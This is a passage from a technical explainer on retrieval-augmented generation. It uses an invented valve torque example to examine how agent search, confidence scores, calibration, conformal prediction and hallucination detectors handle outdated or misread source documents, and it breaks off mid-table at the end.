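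In one run, the agent's third search returned an unhelpful passage. The agent then added the date from the question back to its query and found the right passage on the fourth search. This is the opposite of harmful drift, because the agent restored a detail that its earlier queries had dropped. The 18 questions are a favourable selection, however, because they include only cases where a later search succeeded. On other questions, changing the query led the agent to plausible but wrong evidence.

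*Fishing for Answers* (2025) also found that an iterative agent generally did better than basic RAG, whether the underlying model was Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1. The agent retrieved 59% more often with Qwen3 and 97% more often with DeepSeek-R1, and the study suggests that this accounts for much of the gain. A single-pass system that retrieved more passages at once might therefore get some of the same gain.

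*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared an agent with an enhanced pipeline that had fixed steps for routing, rewriting and reranking. Neither was better overall. The agent was better at rewriting queries to suit the documents, but the pipeline's reranker was better at selecting the most useful documents. The agent cost up to 3.6 times as much as the pipeline.

Recovery also depends on the model. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, the chance of finding the right document after a failed first search varied greatly between systems. Every system was more accurate on questions it answered with one query than on those where it used several. Agents search more when a question is hard, so this difference does not show that the extra searches did harm. Separating the effect of extra searches from that of difficulty requires a comparison on the same questions.

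Searching more can make a model worse at abstaining, even if it improves the model's answers. In the Minecraft test, models were less likely to abstain correctly when they could search again. An agent that keeps looking for an answer the documents don't contain has more chances to find something that resembles one.

An agent usually searches again when it notices a problem, such as an empty result or an irrelevant page. The torque table in revision 3 gives it no reason to do so, because the table is on the right subject and answers the question. Repeated searching is therefore likely to correct missing evidence more often than outdated evidence. The Argonne system scores its own draft and searches again if the score is low, but this would help with revision 3 only if the score took the document's date into account.

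A plant can require a search for later versions of a document instead of leaving it to the agent. Before letting the agent save a torque limit in its notes, the software could look up the document's number in the revision register and return any later version. This adds one step to the run and works even when the agent has no reason to doubt what it found.

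## Why a wrong answer can look certain

An agent that finds revision 3 has no evidence that the torque limit is out of date, and a confidence score next to its answer probably wouldn't alert the technician either. People use the word "confidence" for at least four different measurements.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | In the valve example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote | "45" had a probability of 0.97 |
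| Stated figure | Ask the model for a percentage | The answer ends with "95% confident" |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Nine out of ten answers are 45 N·m |
| Assured wording | Read the sentence | "The limit is 45 N·m", with no "may" or "probably" |

Token probability depends on wording as well as content. If a model is equally likely to write "45 N·m" and "45 newton-metres", each phrase has a lower probability than the value they both express. When a model states its confidence, such as "90% sure", that figure is generated text like the rest of the answer, so nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

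Confidence figures can make answers worse. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with the model's own confidence in each option added to the prompt. When they swapped the highest figure with a lower one, accuracy fell for most of the RAG methods they tested, although the documents and options had not changed. An agent that writes "95% sure" in its notes could mislead its later steps in the same way.

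A system's confident wording may reveal little about the evidence behind its answer. *I Don't Know* (2026) tested RAG systems on 30 questions. A plain system using a GPT model answered confidently 22 times with relevant passages and 19 times with incomplete ones. With a Mistral model, the counts were 19 and 8, so its tone was a better guide to the evidence. Adding a self-check to the GPT system cut its confident answers to 12 with relevant passages and 6 with incomplete ones. This made its tone a better guide too, but the system also became hesitant on ten questions for which it had relevant passages.

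### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

To check this, a team groups test answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here are invented results for 200 questions.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
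|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10, or 10 points. The system is most overconfident on the answers that an operator is least likely to check. The team could correct this by displaying 80% whenever the raw score is about 95%, as long as future questions resemble the test questions.

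A system's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check. Researchers measure separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

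### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned agreement among samples into a score that ignores differences in wording. Their software runs the same prompt ten times, changing only the random seed. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

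$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

$P(C_i)$ is the probability of an answer in group $i$. When the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

Suppose the model answers the valve question ten times without a passage. Four answers are 40 N·m, three are 35 and three are 50. The entropy is

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

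(A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms.) Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30. The score correctly indicates that the model's answers about the limit are unreliable.

Now the search adds the torque table from revision 3 to the prompt, and all ten answers are 45 N·m. They form one group with a share of 1, and because $\ln 1 = 0$, the entropy is 0, which indicates complete certainty even though the answer is wrong.

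The samples agree because they all come from the same prompt, which contains the bad passage. Suppose the search returns an outdated page for 5% of questions, and the model copies the outdated figure in 98% of its samples. Ten samples will then all give that figure for 0.05 × 0.98¹⁰, or 4.1%, of questions. If each sample instead had an independent 4.9% chance of giving an outdated figure, the chance that all ten did would be less than one in a trillion. Drawing more samples from the same prompt would not reveal the mistake.

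Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect a different kind of error, which they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. They warn that the method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording. But these tests left out the context passages, because with them the models were right too often for the researchers to study their errors. The 0.790 figure therefore doesn't measure how well semantic entropy works in RAG.

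*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows" and lists RAG as another safeguard. But RAG can affect semantic entropy. A retrieved page can make the model's sampled answers agree, so they pass the gate whether or not the page is right.

The grouping can also make a good answer look uncertain. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. These answers were compatible, but the software put them in different groups and reported uncertainty. In the valve example, it might separate "35 N·m" from "35 N·m dry, 28 N·m oiled". That warning would be useful if it led the technician to notice the footnote.

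### What happens to the scores under retrieval

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, with and without retrieved passages. They used 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, two 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2 and Mistral), and ten sampled answers per question. The passages came from ordinary searches or were ones they chose by hand as relevant or irrelevant.

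Adding a passage lowered average uncertainty, even when the passage was irrelevant. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Mistral's semantic entropy was 5.66 without a passage, 3.73 with an irrelevant one and 3.26 with a relevant one. The irrelevant passage lowered it by 80% as much as the relevant one did. These values come from a different version of the formula and are not comparable with the 1.09 above. For Llama 2, the irrelevant passage lowered entropy by only about 29% as much as the relevant one.

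Soudani and colleagues also say that an uncertainty score should fall when the retrieved passages support the answer and rise when they contradict it. The table shows how Llama 2's semantic entropy changed on PopQA with keyword search.

| Effect of the passages on the answer | Uncertainty should | Without passages → with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer stayed the same | Fall | 3.78 → 3.21 |
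| Wrong answer became right | Fall | 4.89 → 3.02 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | Rise | 4.16 → 3.55 |
| Right answer became wrong | Rise | 4.15 → 3.55 |

The uncertainty score fell in all four cases. When a right answer became wrong, it fell from 4.83 to 3.69 even with passages that the researchers had picked as relevant, so irrelevant search results alone don't explain why uncertainty did not rise. The score was still somewhat useful after retrieval, because right answers had lower average uncertainty than wrong ones, but a drop in uncertainty is not evidence that retrieval helped.

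Token probability has a similar weakness. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, studied perplexity, which is low when a model finds its own text predictable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th of $N$ tokens. They had four small models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 14B, change one detail in an answer so that the passages no longer supported it. Perplexity separated these answers from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, even after the researchers matched the answers by length.

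It did much worse on answers the models wrote without being told to add an error. With only one passage in the prompt, the AUROC was 0.285 for Gemma on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen on SQuAD. Values below 0.5 mean that unsupported answers usually looked more certain than supported ones. The models may have filled gaps in the passage with familiar facts from their weights, which made the text predictable. Adding a second passage raised both figures to about 0.75. The one-passage estimates are rough because each rests on 100 answers, and only seven of Qwen's were supported.

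On 875 answers from RAGTruth, in which people had marked the unsupported claims, perplexity scored only 0.584 on average. Planted errors therefore seem much easier to detect than errors in ordinary answers. All of these figures are for detecting unsupported claims, which are not necessarily false.

Retrieval doesn't always make a model more certain. When Nguyen and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents to the ten their systems had retrieved, accuracy and certainty fell sharply on two of three question sets. Their questions had fixed options and the original documents stayed in the prompt, so the result doesn't contradict the drop that Soudani and colleagues found. But it means that subtracting a fixed amount from every score won't correct for retrieval.

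These experiments used small open models. Some commercial models do not provide token probabilities, but agreement between repeated samples can be measured for any commercial model. Jeripity Venkata found that large commercial models also follow false statements in their prompts. Their repeated samples would therefore probably agree on a false value too.

### Changing the passages, or removing them

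If shared passages cause false agreement, one remedy is to let each sample retrieve its own passages. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2025) applies this idea to agents that search several times. Its method, R2C, first records the agent's normal run and answer. It then returns to a random point in the run and either rewords the search query, tells the model that the earlier results were unhelpful and a new search is needed, or asks the model to check its final answer. The agent continues from there, and the confidence score is the share of altered runs that end with the original answer.

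Across five agent systems and three question sets, R2C had an average AUROC of 0.82, more than 5% better than the best earlier methods. Each score drew on about 25 different documents instead of 16, and required about three extra runs instead of the ten used by earlier methods. For the valve, a reworded query might find revision 4. Some runs would then return 35 N·m, and the technician would see from the lower agreement that the answer was uncertain. If the store contains only revision 3, every run that finds the table will still return 45 N·m.

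Another approach scores the passage's support for an answer separately from the answer's truth. FRANQ, from Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, splits the probability that a claim is true into two parts:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

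A small model estimates whether the passages support the claim. For long answers, the software estimates the last term by removing the passages and recomputing how likely the answering model was to write the same words. It then calibrates the scores on labelled examples with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never gives a higher raw score a lower probability. About 120 examples were enough for short answers and 300 for long ones.

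In the valve example, suppose the passage supports 45 N·m with probability 0.95, ten identical samples give a 0.98 chance that a supported answer is true, and the model without the passage gives 45 N·m a probability of 0.05. The combined probability that 45 N·m is correct is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 93%. Estimating these probabilities separately does not expose the error, because the 0.98 is valid only if the passage is sound.

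Fadeeva and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o put false facts into half of the retrieved passages. They measured how well each score picked out answers to discard, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal. The support score alone got −0.03, semantic entropy got 0.447 and FRANQ got 0.478. The best middle term for this test was the model's own probability without the passage. In the valve example, using that term would lower the score for 45 N·m to 5%. But the correct 35 N·m from revision 4 would get only about 30%, because this check, like the earlier ones against a model's memory, works only for facts the model has learned.

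Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi proposed a repair with a similar limit. It multiplies a standard uncertainty score by a factor that depends mainly on whether the passage supports the answer. In their best version, the factor is 1.20 if the model's new answer differs from its earlier one and the passage supports neither, and about 0.30 if the passage supports only the new answer. The repair raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on PopQA from 0.638 to 0.725. But it assumes that passages are true, so if revision 3 led the model to change its answer to 45 N·m, the repair would cut the reported uncertainty by about 70%.

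In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) break a question into smaller ones and record the gap in similarity between the top two passages for each. If revision 3 scores 0.82 and revision 4 scores 0.81, the search barely distinguished them, with a gap of only 0.01. Two copies of the correct page would produce the same small gap, so it can help identify passages to check but can't establish that the answer is wrong. They use the gap for diagnosis and did not test whether it predicts errors.

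Comparing a model's answers with and without documents can help reveal errors. Asked about the national descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without documents but "Bosnian" when given documents to combine with its own knowledge. A changed answer is a reason to check the source, although a good search will often change the answer too.

### Conformal prediction

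Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single score, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to RAG by turning questions into multiple-choice ones, because the answer to an open question can have too many valid wordings to list.

The method needs a calibration set of $n$ questions with known answers. The system runs on each question, and the software records $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the right option. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$th smallest of these scores, with

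$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ the share of misses that the team will accept. For a new question, the set contains every option whose $1 - p$ is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set then includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If both revisions are in the prompt and the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to 45 N·m, 0.20 to 35 N·m and less than 0.10 to every other option, the technician sees both 45 and 35. If only revision 3 is in the prompt and 45 has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only 45.

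The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds because, when the new question's score is ranked with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but the questions must be exchangeable, meaning that the new one comes from the same mix as the calibration questions and their order doesn't matter.

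A less accurate model needs larger answer sets to meet the guarantee. On HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, plain RAG was right 54% of the time. Its answer sets contained the right option 92% of the time, but they held an average of 2.65 options, apparently out of three, so an operator would learn little from them. Across all eight datasets, plain RAG's answer sets contained the right answer for 86% to 93% of questions.

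*TRAQ* (2023) extends the guarantee to the search by building one conformal set for the passages and another for the answers. If the passage set misses the relevant passage at most 5% of the time, and the answer set also fails at most 5% of the time, both succeed at least 90% of the time. On BioASQ, the observed rates met the target on average. The ordinary guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage. *TRAQ* therefore also tests a stricter version, which gives 90% confidence that the team's actual threshold will meet the target.

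The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) points out that this average can hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose the search returns a current page for 95% of a plant's questions and an outdated one for 5%. If the set contains the right answer for 94% of the first group and 14% of the second, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 90%. The guarantee is met, but the set omits the right answer for 86% of the questions where a technician is relying on an outdated page.

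The guarantee weakens further when the mix of current and outdated pages changes. If the manufacturer revises many manuals and the plant is slow to update its store, outdated pages might appear for 30% of questions. With the same coverage in each group, overall coverage falls to 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 70%. The model's probabilities and the threshold can stay the same, so nothing on the screen would show the change. *C-RAG* (2024) offers a version of the guarantee for data that shift after calibration, but a plant would still need to find out that its manuals had changed.

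The guarantee also depends on the calibration answers. If a team copied them from revision 3, the sets would reliably contain the outdated limit.

### What a score can tell an operator

In an invented example, a system answers 1,000 questions. For 50 of them, the search finds only an outdated page, and the model confidently gives the wrong figure. For another 100, the model misreads a current page. A good confidence score flags 80 of the misreadings, along with 70 right answers, but it flags none of the 50 outdated answers because the model is confident in them.

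| | All answers | Answers without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 850 |
| Wrong because the model misread the page | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong because the page was outdated | 50 | 50 |
| Error rate | 15% | 8.2% |

The score cuts the error rate almost in half. But outdated pages cause 71% of the remaining errors, up from a third, and those errors appear among the answers the operator has been told to trust. A plant that stopped checking revision numbers because of the score would lose some of that improvement.

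A low score is a good reason to open the manual, search again or ask someone. Operators should read a high score as meaning that the model would probably give the same answer again from the same material. "Ten of ten answers agree, all from revision 3" is more informative to a technician than "98% confident" because it names the document the agreement depends on, and software can look up that document in the revision register.

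If a plant wants to show a confidence percentage, it should calibrate that percentage on its own questions, using answers checked against current documents, and repeat the calibration after major revisions. It should also report results separately for groups such as recently revised equipment, where the average is most likely to mislead.

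## Checking answers against their evidence

A run-time check compares the answer with the retrieved passages before the operator receives it, which a confidence score does not do. If the torque table in revision 4 gives 35 N·m and the answer gives 53, the check can catch the mistake even when the confidence score is high.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check from prompted language models. Suppose the answer for valve V-2117 is "Tighten the bolts to 53 N·m if dry or 28 N·m if oiled, and replace the gasket each time." First, a model splits the answer into claims without access to the retrieved passages, so that their wording can't influence the claims. Software then cuts the retrieved text into overlapping chunks, and a judge model labels each claim against each chunk. Finally, the judge checks each claim again with the whole retrieved text in its prompt.

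| Claim | Chunk with "V-2117" and "35 N·m" | Chunk with "28 N·m if oiled" | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 N·m if dry | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| 28 N·m if oiled | Not found | Not found | Supported |
| Replace the gasket each time | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Neither chunk alone supports the second claim, because one contains the valve's tag and the other contains the figure. The last step corrects this by requiring the whole text to support every claim. This answer fails that test, and the software can then send it to a reviewer, repair it or withhold it.

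### Kinds of detector

Prompted judges are one of four main kinds of detector.

| Detector | Input | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier, such as HHEM | Passages and an answer or claim | One run of a small model | Gives a score without a reason |
| Judge model, such as one with the RAGAS prompt | Passages and an answer or claims | One or more calls to a large model | Often flags sound answers |
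| Span detector, such as LettuceDetect | Passages, question and answer | One run of a small model, after training on labelled answers | Learns the gaps in its training labels |
| Internal-activity detector, such as CORTEX | Passages, answer and a model's activations | One or more runs of an open model, sometimes with gradients | Needs access to a model's internals |

An entailment classifier scores whether one text follows from another. Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is one example, and its open version has only 110 million parameters. A judge model is a general language model instructed to make the same comparison. With the prompt from RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, the judge gives a verdict on each claim in a list. RT4CHART makes many calls to a judge model, but with GPT-4o mini it cost only about one cent per answer.

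*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, whose prompt gives the judge examples of other answers about the same source, in which people have marked the errors. This makes it useful for comparing models on a fixed set of documents. It can't check an answer about a new page, because nobody has annotated answers about that page yet.

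Span detectors learn from answers in which people have marked the unsupported words. These answers usually come from RAGTruth, a set of answers by six language models. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) points out that RAGTruth does not link the answers to the passages they are based on. A detector trained on it learns which words look unsupported, but is not directly taught where the evidence is.

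### Reading a model's internal activity

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, run a finished answer through an open model twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without. They then compare the model's internal representation of each answer token $i$:

$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

The documents should change this representation more for a token that depends on them than for an invented one. But a token can also depend on them indirectly, through an earlier part of the answer. CORTEX therefore computes a second quantity, which subtracts the change in the earlier tokens, weighted by the attention $\alpha_{ij}$ that token $i$ pays to each:

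$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

A small classifier turns both quantities into a score. A final step smooths the scores, because unsupported words usually come in runs. CORTEX can check answers from a closed commercial model, since the open model only has to process the text.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, examine how the model arrives at each part of its answer. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each token back through the network and measure how much every earlier token contributed. Their software then combines the contributions of meaningful words into a graph of links between text fragments. Unsupported fragments tend to depend more on earlier parts of the answer than on the retrieved passages. A small entailment model classifies each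 fragment together with the sources that contributed most to it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that computing gradients for every token makes the method slow.

Neither method would likely catch "45 N·m" if the model copied it from revision 3, because the figure would have come from the passage.

### Results on human-labelled answers

The 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set are news summaries, business descriptions written from data, and responses to everyday questions. Human annotators found unsupported content in 35% of the answers. In September 2026, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues compared detectors on this set in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, taking some results from earlier papers. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags.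 F1 combines the two and is high only if both are.

| Detector | Precision, questions | Recall, questions | F1, questions | Mean F1, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-HAT (trained, 8 billion parameters) | 76.5% | 73.1% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| LettuceDetect large (trained, 396 million) | 65.9% | 75.0% | 70.2% | 72.8% |
| TeQHallu (Gemini 2.5 Flash with a database) | 42.8% | 92.5% | 58.5% | 71.3% |
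| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plain prompt | 30.1% | 97.5% | 45.9% | 61.6% |
| ReDeEP (internal activity, Llama 3 8B) | 55.1% | 75.6% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

RAG-HAT, which dates from 2024, still had the highest mean score. On question answering, the plain Gemini prompt caught nearly every faulty answer, but 70% of its alarms were false. Vukovic and colleagues' method, TeQHallu, has Gemini turn the passages into a database and query it for evidence. This removed some false alarms, but the conversion can lose information. In a manual check of 50 question-answering sources, the database captured everything in only 80%. Vukovic and colleagues write that only RAG-HAT outperforms TeQHallu, but in their table LettuceDetect large and a fine-tuned Llama 2 also have slightly higher mean F1 scores.

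These scores depend on incomplete labels. When other annotators reviewed 408 of the answers to make a set called RAGTruth++, the number of spans marked as errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then relabelled the test set more broadly and found 1.68 times as many faulty answers. About a quarter of the new spans were errors of number or logic. In one, the source reported an illness among 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer said 100 passengers and 5 crew.

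On RAGTruth++, LettuceDetect caught only 23.3% of the faulty answers, perhaps partly because it was trained on the original labels. RT4CHART had an F1 of 77.6% with GPT-4o mini and 88.7% with GLM-4.7, a newer open model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the GPT-4o mini score is 83% higher than that of the best rival, HHEM, which scored 42.4%. However, a single prompt to GPT-4o mini scored 72.7%, so most of that improvement came from using a large model. RT4CHART's extra steps helped more with locating the errors, where they raised F1 from 8.1% to 40.4%.

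CORTEX also does best at locating errors. In the June 2026 paper's tests on RAGTruth questions, CORTEX reached an AUROC of up to 0.937 for individual tokens, compared with 0.908 for the best rival. For whole answers, the best scores were almost equal, at 0.908 and 0.901.

Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 81.8% on answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, ahead of 75.9% for the next-best method, but this lead is not good evidence that their method detects errors better. They seem to count correct answers as the positive class for their own method and faulty answers for several rivals, whose recall figures match whole-number counts out of the 399 faulty answers. About 60% of the answers were correct, so a method that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 75% with correct answers as the positive class.

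In 2025, Tamber and colleagues, some of whom work at Vectara, tested detectors on four human-labelled sets of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound summaries passed, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with its best prompt and 73.0% with the RAGAS prompt, while HHEM averaged 67.1% when it checked one claim at a time. On FaithBench, a set of articles chosen because detectors disagreed about their summaries, the best ordinary method reached 68.8%. FaithJudge, which was given nine annotated summaries of the same article in its prompt, reached 84.0%.

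All these tests use general text, such as news and meeting transcripts. Yu, Zhang and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to highly specialised fields. Scores vary even between kinds of general text. LettuceDetect large, for example, had an F1 of 88.5% on business descriptions but 59.7% on news summaries. The claim checker in DeepHalluBench agreed with human labels less often on scientific claims than on general ones, which suggests that detectors may also do worse on technical material. A score on RAGTruth is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a drug label, a statute or a torque table.

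### False alarms and the reviewer's workload

In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and also flags 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector lowers the error rate among the answers it passes from 5% to 1.2%. But only 40 of its 135 alarms, or 30%, are true, because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones. In general,

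$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $r$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of right answers that it flags.

If each review takes six minutes, reviewing the 135 alarms takes 13.5 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000 answers. The reviewer sees more than two false alarms for every true one and may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a quarter of the true alarms, another ten errors will get through, as many as the detector missed.

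The rates in this example are realistic. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a Llama 2 detector that caught 78.5% of RAGTruth's faulty answers and flagged 10.0% of the sound ones. On that benchmark, 81% of the answers it flagged were faulty, because more than a third of all the answers were. If only 5% of answers were faulty, a detector with the same detection rates would be right about 29% of the answers it flagged.

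F1 can also hide the workload. The next table applies the detectors' results on the broader relabelled set to the 1,000 invented answers. The false-alarm rates are estimates from the published precision and recall, assuming that about 59% of the answers in that set are faulty.

| Detector | Published F1 | Wrong answers caught (of 50) | Right answers flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 68.1% | 27 | about 75 |
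| HHEM | 72.4% | 30 | about 100 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 46 | about 350 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 79.5% | 50 | about 680 |

So many answers in the test set are faulty that a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 74%, higher than HHEM's. RT4CHART's high recall might suit a service that can review every flagged answer, but a team with one reviewer could not keep up. Long answers produce more false alarms when one failed claim is enough to flag the whole answer. If a detector wrongly rejects 1% of sound claims, independently of each other, it will flag 12% of sound answers that contain 13 claims.

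### Repairing an answer

Automatic repair could spare the reviewer some of this work. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested three methods on the 916 answers that their detector had flagged. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B, checked each claim, and the software then changed those that failed. The table gives the share of claims that survived in some form and the share of answers that a separate judge, Llama-3.1-70B, still marked as faulty.

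| Action on a failed claim | Claims kept | Answers still judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete it | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with text from the source, or delete it | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or else replace or delete it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The figures in the last column are too high, because the Llama judge also flagged 78% of the answers that human annotators had labelled clean. The order of the three methods is more reliable, because two other judges ranked them the same way.

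In one example, the claim that failed the check was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacing a claim sometimes went badly wrong. In a restaurant description, an unsupported claim about the ambiance was replaced with a sentence about the menu, and the study still counted the original claim as kept.

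The claim checker also rejected many sound claims. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it rejected overlapped text the annotators had marked. As a result, the software edited 83.5% of the flagged answers the annotators had labelled clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues note that some of these edits may have removed errors the annotators missed.

Deleting a claim that a checker has wrongly rejected can make a good answer dangerous. Suppose an answer correctly gives 35 N·m for dry threads and 28 N·m for oiled ones, but the checker rejects the second claim. Deleting it leaves "35 N·m" with no warning about oil, and the edited answer would pass another faithfulness check. Marking the claim as doubtful and linking it to the source table would avoid this, but the technician would have to read the table.

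### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge model may misread a passage in the same way as the model that wrote the answer. Both may confuse two columns in a badly scanned table, or replace an unusual value with a familiar one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found an answer that changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe", the common placeholder. A judge model with the same bias toward the common name could easily overlook the change.

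Suppose a share $s$ of the wrong answers have a cause that also affects the judge. If the judge misses a share $m_s$ of those and $m_o$ of the others, the overall share it misses is

$$P(\text{miss}) = s\,m_s + (1-s)\,m_o$$

In a hypothetical case, 30% of the errors have a shared cause, and the judge misses 90% of these and 20% of the rest. It then misses 41% of all errors, or about 20 out of 50, compared with 10 in the earlier example.

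RAGTruth's answers come from older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so a judge's recall on their mistakes could overstate its recall on mistakes by its own model family.

The repair experiment gives some indirect evidence that Qwen models may approve each other's decisions. Its claim checker, its rewriting model and one of its three judges were all Qwen2.5 models. Deleting the rejected claims lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to the Qwen judge, 26 according to the Llama judge and 4 according to one based on Gemma 2. There are other explanations for these differences. The Gemma judge rated nearly every answer faulty both before and after the repairs, so its ratings could show little improvement, and the Qwen judge agreed best with the human labels.

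Tamber and colleagues found little sign that models favour their own answers when acting as judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, counting 31 faulty answers of its own and 29 from o3-mini, while o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini first. But a judge can share a model's misreadings without favouring that model overall, and this comparison does not rule that out.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On FaithBench, a majority vote of three models had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 84.0% for o3-mini alone. Ordinary software is less likely to share a language model's errors. For example, it can reject any number that does not appear in the passages, a rule Mulakkayala and colleagues applied to rewritten claims. This rule would catch 53 N·m, but not an answer that swapped the limits for dry and oiled threads, because both numbers are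 in the table.

### Faithful answers that are still wrong

The main objection to all these detectors is that they treat the retrieved passages as true. Yu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RT4CHART can flag correct statements when the passages are incomplete, and can miss errors that the passages support.

The earlier calculation was therefore optimistic if some of the 50 wrong answers accurately repeat a superseded manual. If 20 of them do, the detector can't distinguish those 20 from right answers, so it flags only 10% of them and passes 18. It flags 24 of the other 30 and passes six. In total, 24 wrong answers pass instead of 10, and the error rate among passed answers is 2.7% instead of 1.2%.

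Developers can add checks that do not start from the claims in the answer. The table shows which of these could help in the valve case.

| Fault | Faithfulness check on the answer | Check that could help |
|---|---|---|
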